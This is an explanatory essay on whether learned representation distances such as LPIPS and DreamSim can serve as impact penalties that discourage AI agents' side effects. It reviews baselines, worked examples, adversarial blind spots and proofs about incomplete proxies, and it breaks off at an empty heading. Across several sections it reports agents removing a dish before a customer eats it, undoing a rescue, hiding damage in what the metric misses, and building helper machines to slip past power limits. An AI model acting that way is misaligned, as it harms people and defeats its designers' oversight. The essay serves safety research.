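# Can Learned Representation Distances Reliably Register the Changes Humans Care About?

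## How a learned distance would measure an agent's impact

A learned representation distance is a number that expresses how much two images, or two states of the world, differ. A neural network turns each of them into a vector, and the distance is the gap between the vectors. Engineers use such distances to predict how different two pictures, such as a photograph and a compressed copy of it, will look to people. Research on AI safety suggests also using them to measure how much an AI agent has changed its surroundings, so that its designers can discourage changes nobody asked for.

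Suppose a robot is tidying a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route between the toys on the floor and their box. The robot's reward depends only on how quickly the toys reach the box, so it takes that route and breaks the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that an agent causes and that its task did not require. The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which also explains why penalizing each kind of damage separately is not enough. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but the room also has walls, furniture and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every way of damaging them. Damage that the reward leaves out carries no penalty, so a robot maximizing its reward would cause any amount of it for even a tiny gain on the task.

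Robotics researchers still build tests around this situation. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark of simulated household jobs, most tasks can be completed with an easy strategy that risks damage or a safer one that takes more careful handling. The damage comes from slammed doors, liquids near sensitive objects and things left too close to heat.

### The impact penalty

An impact penalty replaces the list of forbidden damage with a single term. The designer subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to how far the world has moved from some state of comparison, which researchers call the baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most proposals. With a learned distance in it, the formula becomes

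$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d\big(\varphi(s_t), \varphi(b_t)\big)$$

where s is the state of the room at time t, b is the baseline at the same time, and the first term pays the robot for tidying. The rest depends on four choices.

The encoder φ is a neural network that turns an image, a text or a state into a vector, called the embedding. For the robot, the input would probably be a camera image of the room. The encoder determines which differences can affect the result. If it gives the same embedding to the room with the whole vase and the room with the broken one, the rest of the formula can't distinguish them.

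The distance d determines how much each difference that the representation preserves counts. Amodei and colleagues warned that a penalty may be very sensitive to the choice of both representation and metric. In their example, these choices determine whether a spinning fan is treated as a constant part of the room or as something that constantly changes it.

The baseline determines which changes count as the robot's. The number λ, which is zero or larger, sets how heavily those changes weigh against task reward.

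λ has a harder job than it seems to, because the formula contains no mark for the changes that the task does require. Toys moving into a box alter the picture too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explained how λ can separate the two anyway, by comparing the vase with an omelette. Walking round the vase costs the agent a little time, so a modest penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and there the reward for the finished dish outweighs the penalty.

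This works only if λ is about right. Lindner and colleagues noted that when λ is too small, the penalty does little to prevent damage, and when it is too large, the agent stops doing its job. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves as intended, but lowering it in fixed steps can skip from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. In the *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) experiments, where agents build and remove patterns in a simulated world, a penalty during training almost always reduced performance. On one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

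The idea of comparing worlds through vectors is older than its learned version. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave an AI the utility U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R represents impact and μ plays the role of λ. One of their definitions of R describes the world by a vector of millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. R then compares how probable each vector is with the AI switched on and with it off. The description is deliberately coarse because every action rearranges some atoms, so a measure that registered everything would make all actions high-impact. An embedding can be read as a learned substitute for that hand-picked list. However, Armstrong and Levinstein wanted variables so numerous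 and varied that a powerful AI could not take control without disturbing some of them, while an encoder keeps whatever was useful in its training, which need not include such variables.

### Three baselines

The start-state baseline is the room as it was when the robot began, and one photograph is enough to record it. It works well when only the robot moves things. But if a child eats an apple, the penalty rises even though the robot didn't cause the change, so the robot can score better by taking the apple away before the child can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues showed this interference in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where agents with a start-state penalty removed a dish from the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

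The inaction baseline is the state the room would now be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The apple is then missing from both states being compared, so the robot isn't penalized for its absence. The flaw in this baseline is what Krakovna and colleagues called offsetting. Their agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the rescued vase counted as a deviation, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

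The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. The robot is penalized once for each change, when it happens, so it gains nothing by undoing the task afterwards. Comparing only the immediate states misses delayed effects. If the robot sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, it would break in the baseline too. Simulating both states forward with no further action and comparing the two futures fixes this.

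Stepwise inaction remains a common choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considered the same three options and chose it. But stepwise inaction also removes some behaviour that people would want. Lindner and colleagues discussed an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. With forward simulation, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce the penalty. Doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when the agent is driving a car on a motorway.

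Another difficulty for learned distances is that the inaction baseline never occurs, so a model has to predict it. The penalty then compares an observed embedding with a predicted one. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what did happen cannot, on its own, work out what a different action would have led to under the same hidden disturbance. It returns an average over possible disturbances instead. Suppose a gust through the window tips over a plant while the robot is tidying. The right baseline has the plant on the floor, since the gust would have come anyway. A model that averages over gusts and still air will predict a mostly upright plant, so the penalty will count the fall as part of the robot's impact.

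### From two pictures to one number

There are two common ways to compute the distance itself. The better known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built on networks for image classification. Such a network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a grid of feature vectors, one for every location. LPIPS passes both pictures through the network and, at several layers, scales every feature vector to length one. It subtracts the vectors at matching locations, multiplies each component by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over locations and sums over layers:

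$$d(x, y) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{x}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here x and y are the two pictures, l runs over the layers, H and W are the height and width of a layer's grid, hats mark vectors of length one, and ⊙ means multiplying component by component. The weights w are learned from human judgments. For VGG, one of the networks Zhang and colleagues used, there are 1,472 of these weights, and in the simplest variant they are the only part trained on those judgments.

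The other way keeps no grid. The encoder gives the whole picture a single vector, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(y)}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert \, \lVert \varphi(y) \rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their distance is 0.04. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) applied this distance to the embeddings of large vision models, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and then tuned a combination of such models on human judgments. The squared gap between two vectors of length one is exactly twice their cosine distance, so LPIPS with every weight set to one is twice the cosine distance at each location, averaged over locations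 and summed over layers.

Both numbers can be zero for inputs that differ, partly because the final arithmetic discards some differences. Cosine distance ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance zero, and LPIPS also discards length when it normalises. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) restates the LPIPS formula and makes explicit that its weights can be zero. A component with zero weight has no effect on the distance.

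Most of the loss comes earlier, inside the encoder. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, pointed out that VGG, like most networks of its kind, discards information at each stage, so different pictures can arrive at the same features. For whole-image embeddings a count of dimensions settles the matter. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, an embedding usually of some hundreds or a few thousand, and no continuous function can squeeze the larger space into the smaller one and still keep every pair of points apart. Mathematicians call a distance of this sort a pseudometric, and Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use that word for the one that CLIP induces. (They take the square root of the cosine distance, because without it the triangle inequality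 fails.)

Ding and colleagues closed the gap in their own measure by adding the raw picture as an extra layer, which guarantees that only identical pictures have identical representations. But a hairline crack in the vase that alters a few dozen pixels could still produce a distance close to zero. Some differences should also produce a distance of zero. Armstrong and Levinstein merged worlds on purpose, and a distance that reacted to every flicker of the light would be useless to the robot's designer. A useful distance would ignore only the differences that people don't care about.

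### The two-alternative test

A perceptual metric is a learned distance that is meant to predict how different two images look to people. Researchers check it against human comparisons, because people are better at comparing images than at putting consistent numbers on similarity. In a two-alternative test, a person sees a reference image and two others, and picks the one closer to the reference. The reference might be a photograph of the tidy room, and the other two a slightly blurred copy and a sharp picture in which the vase lies in pieces. The metric's score is the share of cases in which the image with the smaller learned distance to the reference is the one the person picked.

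Scores on Zhang and colleagues' evaluation sets are not comparable with scores on Fu and colleagues' collection, because the two handle disagreement between people differently. Zhang and colleagues collected five answers per case and gave partial credit, so if four people out of five choose the blurred copy, a metric that also chooses it scores 80%. When a fraction p of people choose one image, a typical person's expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which for p = 0.8 is 68%, lower than the metric's score. Fu and colleagues wanted cases without such disagreement, so they started from 100,000 triplets of images, dropped those on which people differed over ten rounds of questioning, and kept 20,019 with at least six unanimous votes each.

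BAPPS, the collection by Zhang and colleagues, consists of patches 64 pixels wide with distortions such as blur, noise and compression. NIGHTS, the collection by Fu and colleagues, contains whole synthetic images that vary in pose, layout or the number of objects. These variations are closer to the changes that happen in a room with a robot.

Even a careful test of this kind has to specify what "closer" means. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) argued that LPIPS, DreamSim and similar metrics combine many kinds of similarity into one number, so they asked people to judge images by a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background. A room with a broken vase is very close to the same room with the vase intact in colour and background, but far from it in the state of the vase.

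Another limitation is that the test depends only on which of two distances is smaller, while an impact penalty multiplies the distance itself by λ. Squaring every distance would therefore leave the test score unchanged but change the relative penalties. If tidying moves the embedding by 0.2 and breaking the vase moves it by 0.1, the penalty for the vase is half the penalty for tidying. After squaring, it is a quarter. Agreement with people in two-alternative tests can support the claim that a metric puts changes in the right order, but it doesn't show whether the metric gets their sizes right.

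### False alarms and misses

According to *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019), a distance matches human perception if it is large when people see a large dissimilarity and small when they consider the images similar. Either condition can fail on its own. A false alarm is a large distance between two things that people see as the same, and a miss is a small distance between two things that differ in a way people notice or care about. An impact penalty needs to register changes people care about even when they can't see them, since a crack at the back of the vase is damage whether or not it shows in the picture.

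Some invented numbers illustrate how each error affects the robot. Suppose that tidying by the short route earns a reward of 10 but breaks the vase, while the detour earns 9.5 and spares it. Staying idle earns 0 and leaves the room at its baseline. Tidying adds 0.2 to the distance on either route, and breaking the vase adds another 0.1, assuming for simplicity that the contributions add up. The detour then beats the short route if 0.1 × λ is more than 0.5, which means λ > 5. It beats staying idle if 0.2 × λ is less than 9.5, which means λ < 47.5. Between those limits, the robot tidies the room without breaking the vase.

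Suppose the distance also raises a false alarm. The robot must switch on a lamp to find the toys, which no one minds, but the new light shifts the embedding by 2.0. The detour now has a distance of 2.2 and scores better than doing nothing only if λ is below about 4.3. Protecting the vase still requires a λ above 5, so no value meets both conditions. At the old settings, the robot does nothing. If the designer lowers λ to get it moving, it takes the short route and breaks the vase. A false alarm can therefore lead to damage, but only after a person has weakened the penalty.

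A miss occurs when the distance barely registers a change that matters. If the lamp is removed again and the broken vase adds 0.005 instead of 0.1, protecting the vase would take a λ above 100, but the robot stops working altogether at a much lower λ. At any λ where it still tidies, it breaks the vase and incurs almost no penalty for it. If the broken vase adds exactly zero, no λ will protect it.

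False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A robot standing idle beside a pile of toys gives people a reason to check, and they will find that a lamp caused the high reading. After a miss, the toys are in the box and the penalty is low, just as they would be if all had gone well, so an agent can use a miss to hide its impact.

There are three main views on whether a learned distance could do this in practice. The first is that broadly trained encoders already respond to much of what people notice, so distances between their embeddings are a usable general measure of change where no list of forbidden damage could be complete. The second is that good average agreement with people gives little protection, because an agent that optimises against a distance will find and exploit whatever the distance misses. The third is that a penalty should track what becomes possible or impossible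 afterwards, rather than visible change. Attainable utility preservation does this by penalising shifts in how well the agent could pursue other goals.

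## The case for using learned distances

People who favour learned distances point first to the failure of the alternatives. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh call it "clearly intractable" to list everything an AI system should not do in its reward. Penalising change in general avoids the need for such a list, but the designer must then measure change, and the obvious measures work badly.

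The simplest measure compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Suppose the robot's camera takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255. If a passing cloud lowers every value by 10, the squared differences add up to about 15 million. The broken vase changes each value in a patch of 800 pixels by 60, which adds up to about 8.6 million, so the cloud counts as the larger change. A slight nudge of the camera can have a similar effect, because every edge in the picture moves.

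Measuring physical objects doesn't solve the problem either, because physics alone doesn't determine which changes are large in the sense that matters to people. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

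A broadly trained encoder seems to avoid this problem. Its training on many kinds of pictures makes it respond more to objects and scenes than to individual pixels, and its distances often agree with human judgments on ordinary images. Robotics researchers already use such distances for planning. DINO-WM is a latent world model, a network that predicts the embeddings of future observations from planned actions. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes how it searches for actions whose predicted result lies close to the embedding of a goal picture. V-JEPA 2 plans robot movements similarly, but with a different distance formula. An impact penalty would use the same kind of distance, measured to the baseline instead of the goal.

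### Very many features instead of a list

Armstrong and Levinstein chose their variables by hand, but their reasons for wanting so many of them also apply to embeddings. Each added variable is another constraint on the AI, which makes it harder for a plan with a large impact to satisfy all the constraints. They are meant to stop the AI before it makes sweeping changes, since an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value.

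Their penalty is

$$R = \max_{w} \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

where X is the event that the AI gets switched on, and V_w is the vector of values that describes world w. If some combination of values has a probability of 0.3 with the AI off and 0.5 with it on, R is at least 0.2. Working with probabilities keeps chance effects out of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election because of the apricots. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the probabilities barely change.

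The variables don't need precise meanings. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a certain wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry something else, and the comparison would still work. This helps the case for embeddings, whose components rarely have a meaning anyone can name. However, the designer has to leave out variables that change merely because the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption.

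Naiff and Goel rewrote the idea in a form that an encoder would fit directly. They take N functions, each of which gives one number for a state, and stack the results into a vector Φ. One possible measure of impact is then the expected size of the largest gap between the vector for the actual state and the vector for the baseline:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(b_t) \rVert_\infty\big]$$

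This measure takes the largest gap, so one feature that changes a lot counts in full even when thousands of others stay the same. Cosine distance combines all the components, so a change in one can have little effect on the result. A learned version of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal would therefore depend on the choice of distance as well as the encoder.

Naiff and Goel also argued that a machine may learn what counts as impact more easily than it learns what people value. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a large change, but not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about the size of a change, the designer can use the highest estimate. A feature that nobody cares about in itself can still be useful if a significant change in it means that something people care about has also changed. The moon's disappearance would count as a large impact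 even for people who don't care about the moon, because of its knock-on effects. The measure also has to be accurate mainly for small impacts, because the agent is supposed to stay near the baseline. Further from the baseline, the measure only needs to steer the agent back. Overestimates make the agent less useful rather than less safe, although the lamp example shows that this holds only if nobody lowers λ in response.

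Another advantage of a learned distance between states of the world is that it registers a change whichever machine made it, provided the change shows up in the features. Some impact measures instead track the agent's own abilities, and an agent may get around a limit on its power by building a second machine to act for it.

### A penalty that carries over between jobs

Amodei and colleagues suggested learning the penalty itself, which they called an impact regularizer. They reasoned that side effects vary less between tasks than goals do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. The designer would train a system on many tasks, with separate parameters for the goal and for side effects, and then replace only the goal parameters for a new task. A penalty that had proved safe on one task might also be easier to certify for the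 next.

Keeping the penalty separate could make an agent easier to understand. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the relative reachability penalty, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a low-impact term learned from human preferences would probably make the reward function more interpretable. Naiff and Goel outlined one way to learn such a term, in which the agent first learns a model of the world. People then rate the impact of various outcomes, and a separate classifier learns from their ratings without changing the model.

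Amodei and colleagues proposed, but did not run, an experiment in which an agent moves a block through a simulated space full of vases. The vases would be rearranged every episode, and the experiment would test whether the agent learned to avoid them without being explicitly told to. Later tests would use real environments and entirely new applications. The proposal does not specify how the penalty should represent the world. A pretrained encoder could provide the features, and human ratings could determine their weights, much as LPIPS learns its weights from human comparisons.

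### Charging only for the final difference

The penalty formula in the previous section subtracts the distance at every step. A robot that lifts the vase out of its way, tidies up and puts the vase back pays for each moment that the vase is out of place. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, developed distance-impact penalties, which charge for changes in the distance instead. Writing d_t for the distance between the state and the baseline at time t, the charge for one step is

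$$p_t = \gamma \, d_{t+1} - d_t$$

The discount factor γ is a number, usually slightly below one, by which the agent multiplies future rewards for each step of delay. Moving away from the baseline generally costs the robot something, and moving back earns a refund. Over T steps, the discounted charges add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \, d_{t+1} - d_t \big) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

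Every distance between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The robot starts at its baseline, so d_0 is zero and only the final distance remains. This is why the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, which Griffin and colleagues prove as their central result.

Suppose moving the vase raises the distance to 0.3, the distance stays there for one more step, and putting the vase back returns it to zero. With γ = 0.9, the three charges are 0.27, −0.03 and −0.3. After discounting, they become 0.27, −0.027 and −0.243, which add up to zero. If the robot breaks the vase while putting it back and the distance ends at 0.1, the total is 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729.

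The refund gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself. In Lindner and colleagues' shopping example, a stepwise penalty gave the agent no credit for closing the door behind it, whereas here the agent would recover the penalty for opening it. But with an inaction baseline, the refund also brings back the offsetting problem, because the agent earns one by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Naiff and Goel consider some short-term offsetting desirable and worry more about agents that reverse old changes people have come to rely on. Harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as frightening the cat, incurs no net penalty.

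Griffin and colleagues also analysed what happens when the penalty is somewhat wrong, which matters because a learned distance will never be exact. They proved conditions under which the best policy stays the same and gave error bounds for optimal policies. For example, if the learned distance is off by at most ε in every final state the robot can reach, the total penalty is off by at most λε, and the policy that looks best can fall short of the truly best one by at most 2λε. A low average error isn't enough for this guarantee, because the error could still be large in some reachable states.

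In experiments, the penalties prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds while still allowing agents to complete their tasks. Grid worlds are small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. The results support the construction, but because a program can read the contents of each square directly, they don't show that an encoder could supply the distance from camera images.

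### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

A general penalty also applies to the changes that a task requires. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) avoids this by dividing the state into variables, such as the agent's position and whether a certain plant is still standing. Its agents learn skills, which are reusable pieces of behaviour, and each skill has a target variable. The agent receives a reward for controlling the target and a penalty for changing anything else.

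The penalty is a weighted norm. It multiplies the change in each non-target variable by a weight, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Each weight is λ divided by the variable's range, so no variable can contribute more than λ, whatever its scale. With λ = 10, the value used in two of the three algorithms, destroying one plant gives a penalty of 10 and destroying two gives about 14.1.

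Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the skills in three grid worlds, two of which had incomplete rewards. In ForageWorld, the agent earned a reward for collecting resources and reaching a corner, regardless of how many plants it trampled. In MudWorld, it had to fetch a treasure through a patch of mud and then wash, but the reward included no penalty for tracking mud across clean squares. Agents with focused skills completed the full task in both worlds, including the part the reward left out. Agents with the other skills maximised the incomplete reward at the expense of the full task. With λ set to zero, even agents with focused skills could not complete MudWorld, and a very high λ made performance slightly worse.

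A limitation of DUSDi, a competing method, shows why measuring the size of a change can help. DUSDi discourages skills from affecting non-target variables in different ways, but it doesn't discourage effects that all skills share. If every skill of a robot arm knocks over the same cup of coffee, the state of the cup contains no information about which skill the robot chose, so DUSDi doesn't penalise the spill. A distance from the starting state, by contrast, registers the spill every time.

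The agents did not have to learn any of these variables, because the environment supplied them. This is a large advantage over an embedding, which has no component reserved for the toys, so the designer cannot simply set the toys' weight to zero and leave the vase's weight alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues hope to extend the method to other ways of representing states.

None of these proposals has yet shown that an impact penalty works on the embeddings of a broadly trained encoder. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables are hand-picked, and the experiments on distance-impact penalties and focused skills used grid worlds. Amodei and colleagues proposed a learned penalty but didn't build one. Planners such as DINO-WM use learned encoders, but to reach goals rather than to limit side effects.

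### What a robot can put in front of a camera

The best-known objection to learned distances comes from adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Such an alteration might give the room with the broken vase almost the same embedding as the room with the vase intact.

The proponents' best reply is that a robot cannot make most of these alterations. An attacker who edits a 224 by 224 pixel color image directly can change all 150,528 of its numbers, while a robot can only move objects. If the room contains 20 rigid objects, each with three coordinates for position and three for rotation, the robot controls 120 numbers. It can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and most known blind spots may lie outside that fraction.

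This reply comes from research on attacks against cars and other machines. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that pedestrians and drivers can affect a car's camera image only in physically realistic ways, so they can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. Adam Gleave, who worked on that study, said in MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* that an attacker who breaks a system by adding a little noise "doesn't seem realistic".

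Early experiments with physical objects seemed to support this. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues found that existing printed patterns did not disrupt detection from a moving camera, and suggested that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. A follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), added that a successful pattern would have to work across many scales, viewing angles and lighting conditions.

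Later work weakened the general form of the argument. *NaturalAE* (2020) presented physical adversarial examples that fool object detectors under real-world conditions while looking similar to the original images. *Adversarial Policies* also showed that an agent can mislead another through its actions, without tampering with the other agent's input. So physical limits don't rule out errors, but blind spots could still be rare among the arrangements of ordinary objects that a household robot can produce. The 2017 follow-up is also a reason for caution here, because if a search can find an error close to almost any picture, blind spots must lie close to most pictures, even if they occupy little space in total. The robot's pictures might be close to many blind spots without ever falling inside one.

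Whether they do is a question that an experiment can answer. For a given room, encoder and set of actions, the claim is that every damaging way of doing the task produces a noticeably larger distance than the best harmless way, however hard the agent searches. The penalty protects the room if

$$d_{\text{damage}} - d_{\text{harmless}} > \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

where g is the extra task reward that the robot can gain by causing the damage. In the vase example, g is 0.5. With λ = 10, the damage must add more than 0.05 to the distance. A broken vase that adds 0.1 meets the condition, and one that adds 0.005 refutes the claim for that encoder.

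A fair test would let a planner, a search procedure that picks the action sequence with the best predicted score, look for damage that receives a low penalty. It would exclude tricks such as covering the lens or holding a photograph in front of it, which need separate safeguards. It would also have to measure the distance on pictures of the states the robot actually reaches. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that planners that control only actions can still exploit errors in a world model's predictions, so a low predicted distance would not show that the distance is low in those states.

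## The case that an optimising agent will exploit whatever the distance misses

Even if blind spots are rare among the possible arrangements of a room, a robot can end up in one because it carries out the available plan with the best score rather than picking an arrangement at random.

An impact penalty in effect penalises each change by λ times the amount by which it raises the distance. Some changes that people care about incur only a small penalty, because the encoder hardly responds to them. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty makes a change whenever it adds more reward than penalty, and if two ways of doing a job bring the same reward, it chooses the one with the smaller penalty. Its impact therefore shifts into the changes that the distance misses. Raising λ multiplies every penalty by the same factor, so the penalties for these changes stay small relative to the others.

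Lindner and colleagues described an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless waste such as oxygen, and others release toxic waste. Since the penalty depends only on mass, the AI will prefer a reaction with little waste even if most of that waste is toxic. Tuning λ doesn't solve this, just as it didn't for the broken vase that barely registered.

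The agent needs no intent to deceive. A search procedure that ranks plans by score would make the same choice without any representation of the people it affects. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume only that an agent behaves as if it were maximising something, a common assumption in economics. They build on a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom, who proved that people with several duties shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang derive a similar result for AI, showing that an agent that has limited effort and responds at all to its evaluation will generally put too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

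### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal is certain to do harm. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, such as the tidiness of the floor and the condition of the vase. People's utility depends on all of them. The robot's goal, which they call the proxy, depends on only some. The model makes four main assumptions:

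- Utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. The proxy does the same for the attributes it includes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot optimises completely, so it eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraints allow.

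Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest value. To prove this, suppose the proxy omits the vase, and the vase could still get worse. Letting it get slightly worse frees resources that the robot can use to increase tidiness. That raises the proxy, so the world had not yet reached the robot's best state.

The second theorem applies when, for every level of utility, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are at least that good form a bounded region (formally, a compact one). Complete optimisation of the proxy then pushes utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. In one example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. With every proxy that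 included only two of these attributes, total utility rose at first and then fell.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss impact avoidance as a remedy in the same paper. If the robot holds all the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for people. But they consider it difficult to make a robot do this for a large and unknown set of attributes. A learned distance is an attempt to cover that set. If the encoder drops some of the attributes, the penalty omits them too, and the original problem returns.

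One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that its result depends heavily on its assumptions. The paper assumes that more of an attribute is always better, which isn't true of room temperature, for example. Many attributes also don't compete with the task for resources. A robot saves time by breaking a vase in its way but saves nothing by breaking one on a distant shelf, so the proof's step of freeing resources fails for the distant vase. Another reviewer objected that holding omitted attributes constant invites interference, much as a start-state baseline does. For example, a robot might have to keep cutting a growing tree to stop its height from changing.

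In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth found further limits. In his example, people value the sum of two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, and the world must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that includes only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where the total was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where the total was 4, because y had little room to fall. Neth also pointed out that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even when utility has one.

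He therefore proposed a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state in which that feature reaches its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they started. For a household robot, the condition is plausible for some features, such as whether the gas is off, and less so for others, such as whether the cushions are straight.

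Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that omit some attributes, but encoders often register a feature and give it too little weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends their model to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant AI values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong trade-off it can sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. How bad such a proxy can be depends on which combinations of attributes are possible.

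### An example with two variables

Suppose a robot has to dry a wet floor. It can move a large fan closer, which changes much of the picture, or turn up a heater with a small dial, which changes a few pixels. Let u be the change in the fan's position and v the change in the dial, in units chosen so that people care equally about one unit of each. The fan has a weight of 1 in the embedding and the dial a weight of 0.05. Each unit of either earns one unit of reward. With squared distance as the penalty, the robot maximises

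$$u + v - \lambda\,(u^2 + 0.0025\,v^2)$$

where 0.0025 is the square of 0.05. At the best plan, a small further change in either variable adds as much penalty as reward:

$$1 = 2\lambda u, \qquad 1 = 0.005\,\lambda v$$

The solution is u = 1/(2λ) and v = 200/λ. With λ = 10, the robot moves the fan by 0.05 and turns the dial by 20, a ratio of 400 to 1. If the dial had full weight, the robot would turn it by only 0.05, and the true squared change, u² + v², would be 0.005. Instead, the true squared change is about 400, while the measured squared distance is about 1.

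Raising λ to 100 shrinks both changes tenfold, to 0.005 for the fan and 2 for the dial, but the ratio stays at 400. To shrink the dial's change to 0.05, the designer would need λ = 4,000, and then the robot would move the fan by only 0.000125 and dry almost nothing. Experiments with language models gave a similar result. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varied how heavily its scoring rules punished bad outcomes, with multipliers from 0 to 20. It also tried constraints on training. These narrowed or slowed the models' exploration, but didn't fundamentally change what the models were optimising.

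The same distance would look fairly good in a test on ordinary changes. Suppose that u and v are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of such a variable has variance 2, so the correlation between the measured and the true squared change is

$$\frac{2 + 0.0025 \times 2}{\sqrt{2 + 0.0025^2 \times 2}\;\sqrt{2 + 2}} \approx 0.71$$

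If people judged pairs of these changes by their true size, the distance would also put about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. But the robot always chooses a change in which v is 400 times as large as u, and only about one random change in 630 has a ratio that high. The dial's metric leverage, meaning its average contribution to the squared distance, is only 1/400 of the fan's, and the robot's optimum depends on that fraction.

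### Why agreement on ordinary pairs is weak evidence

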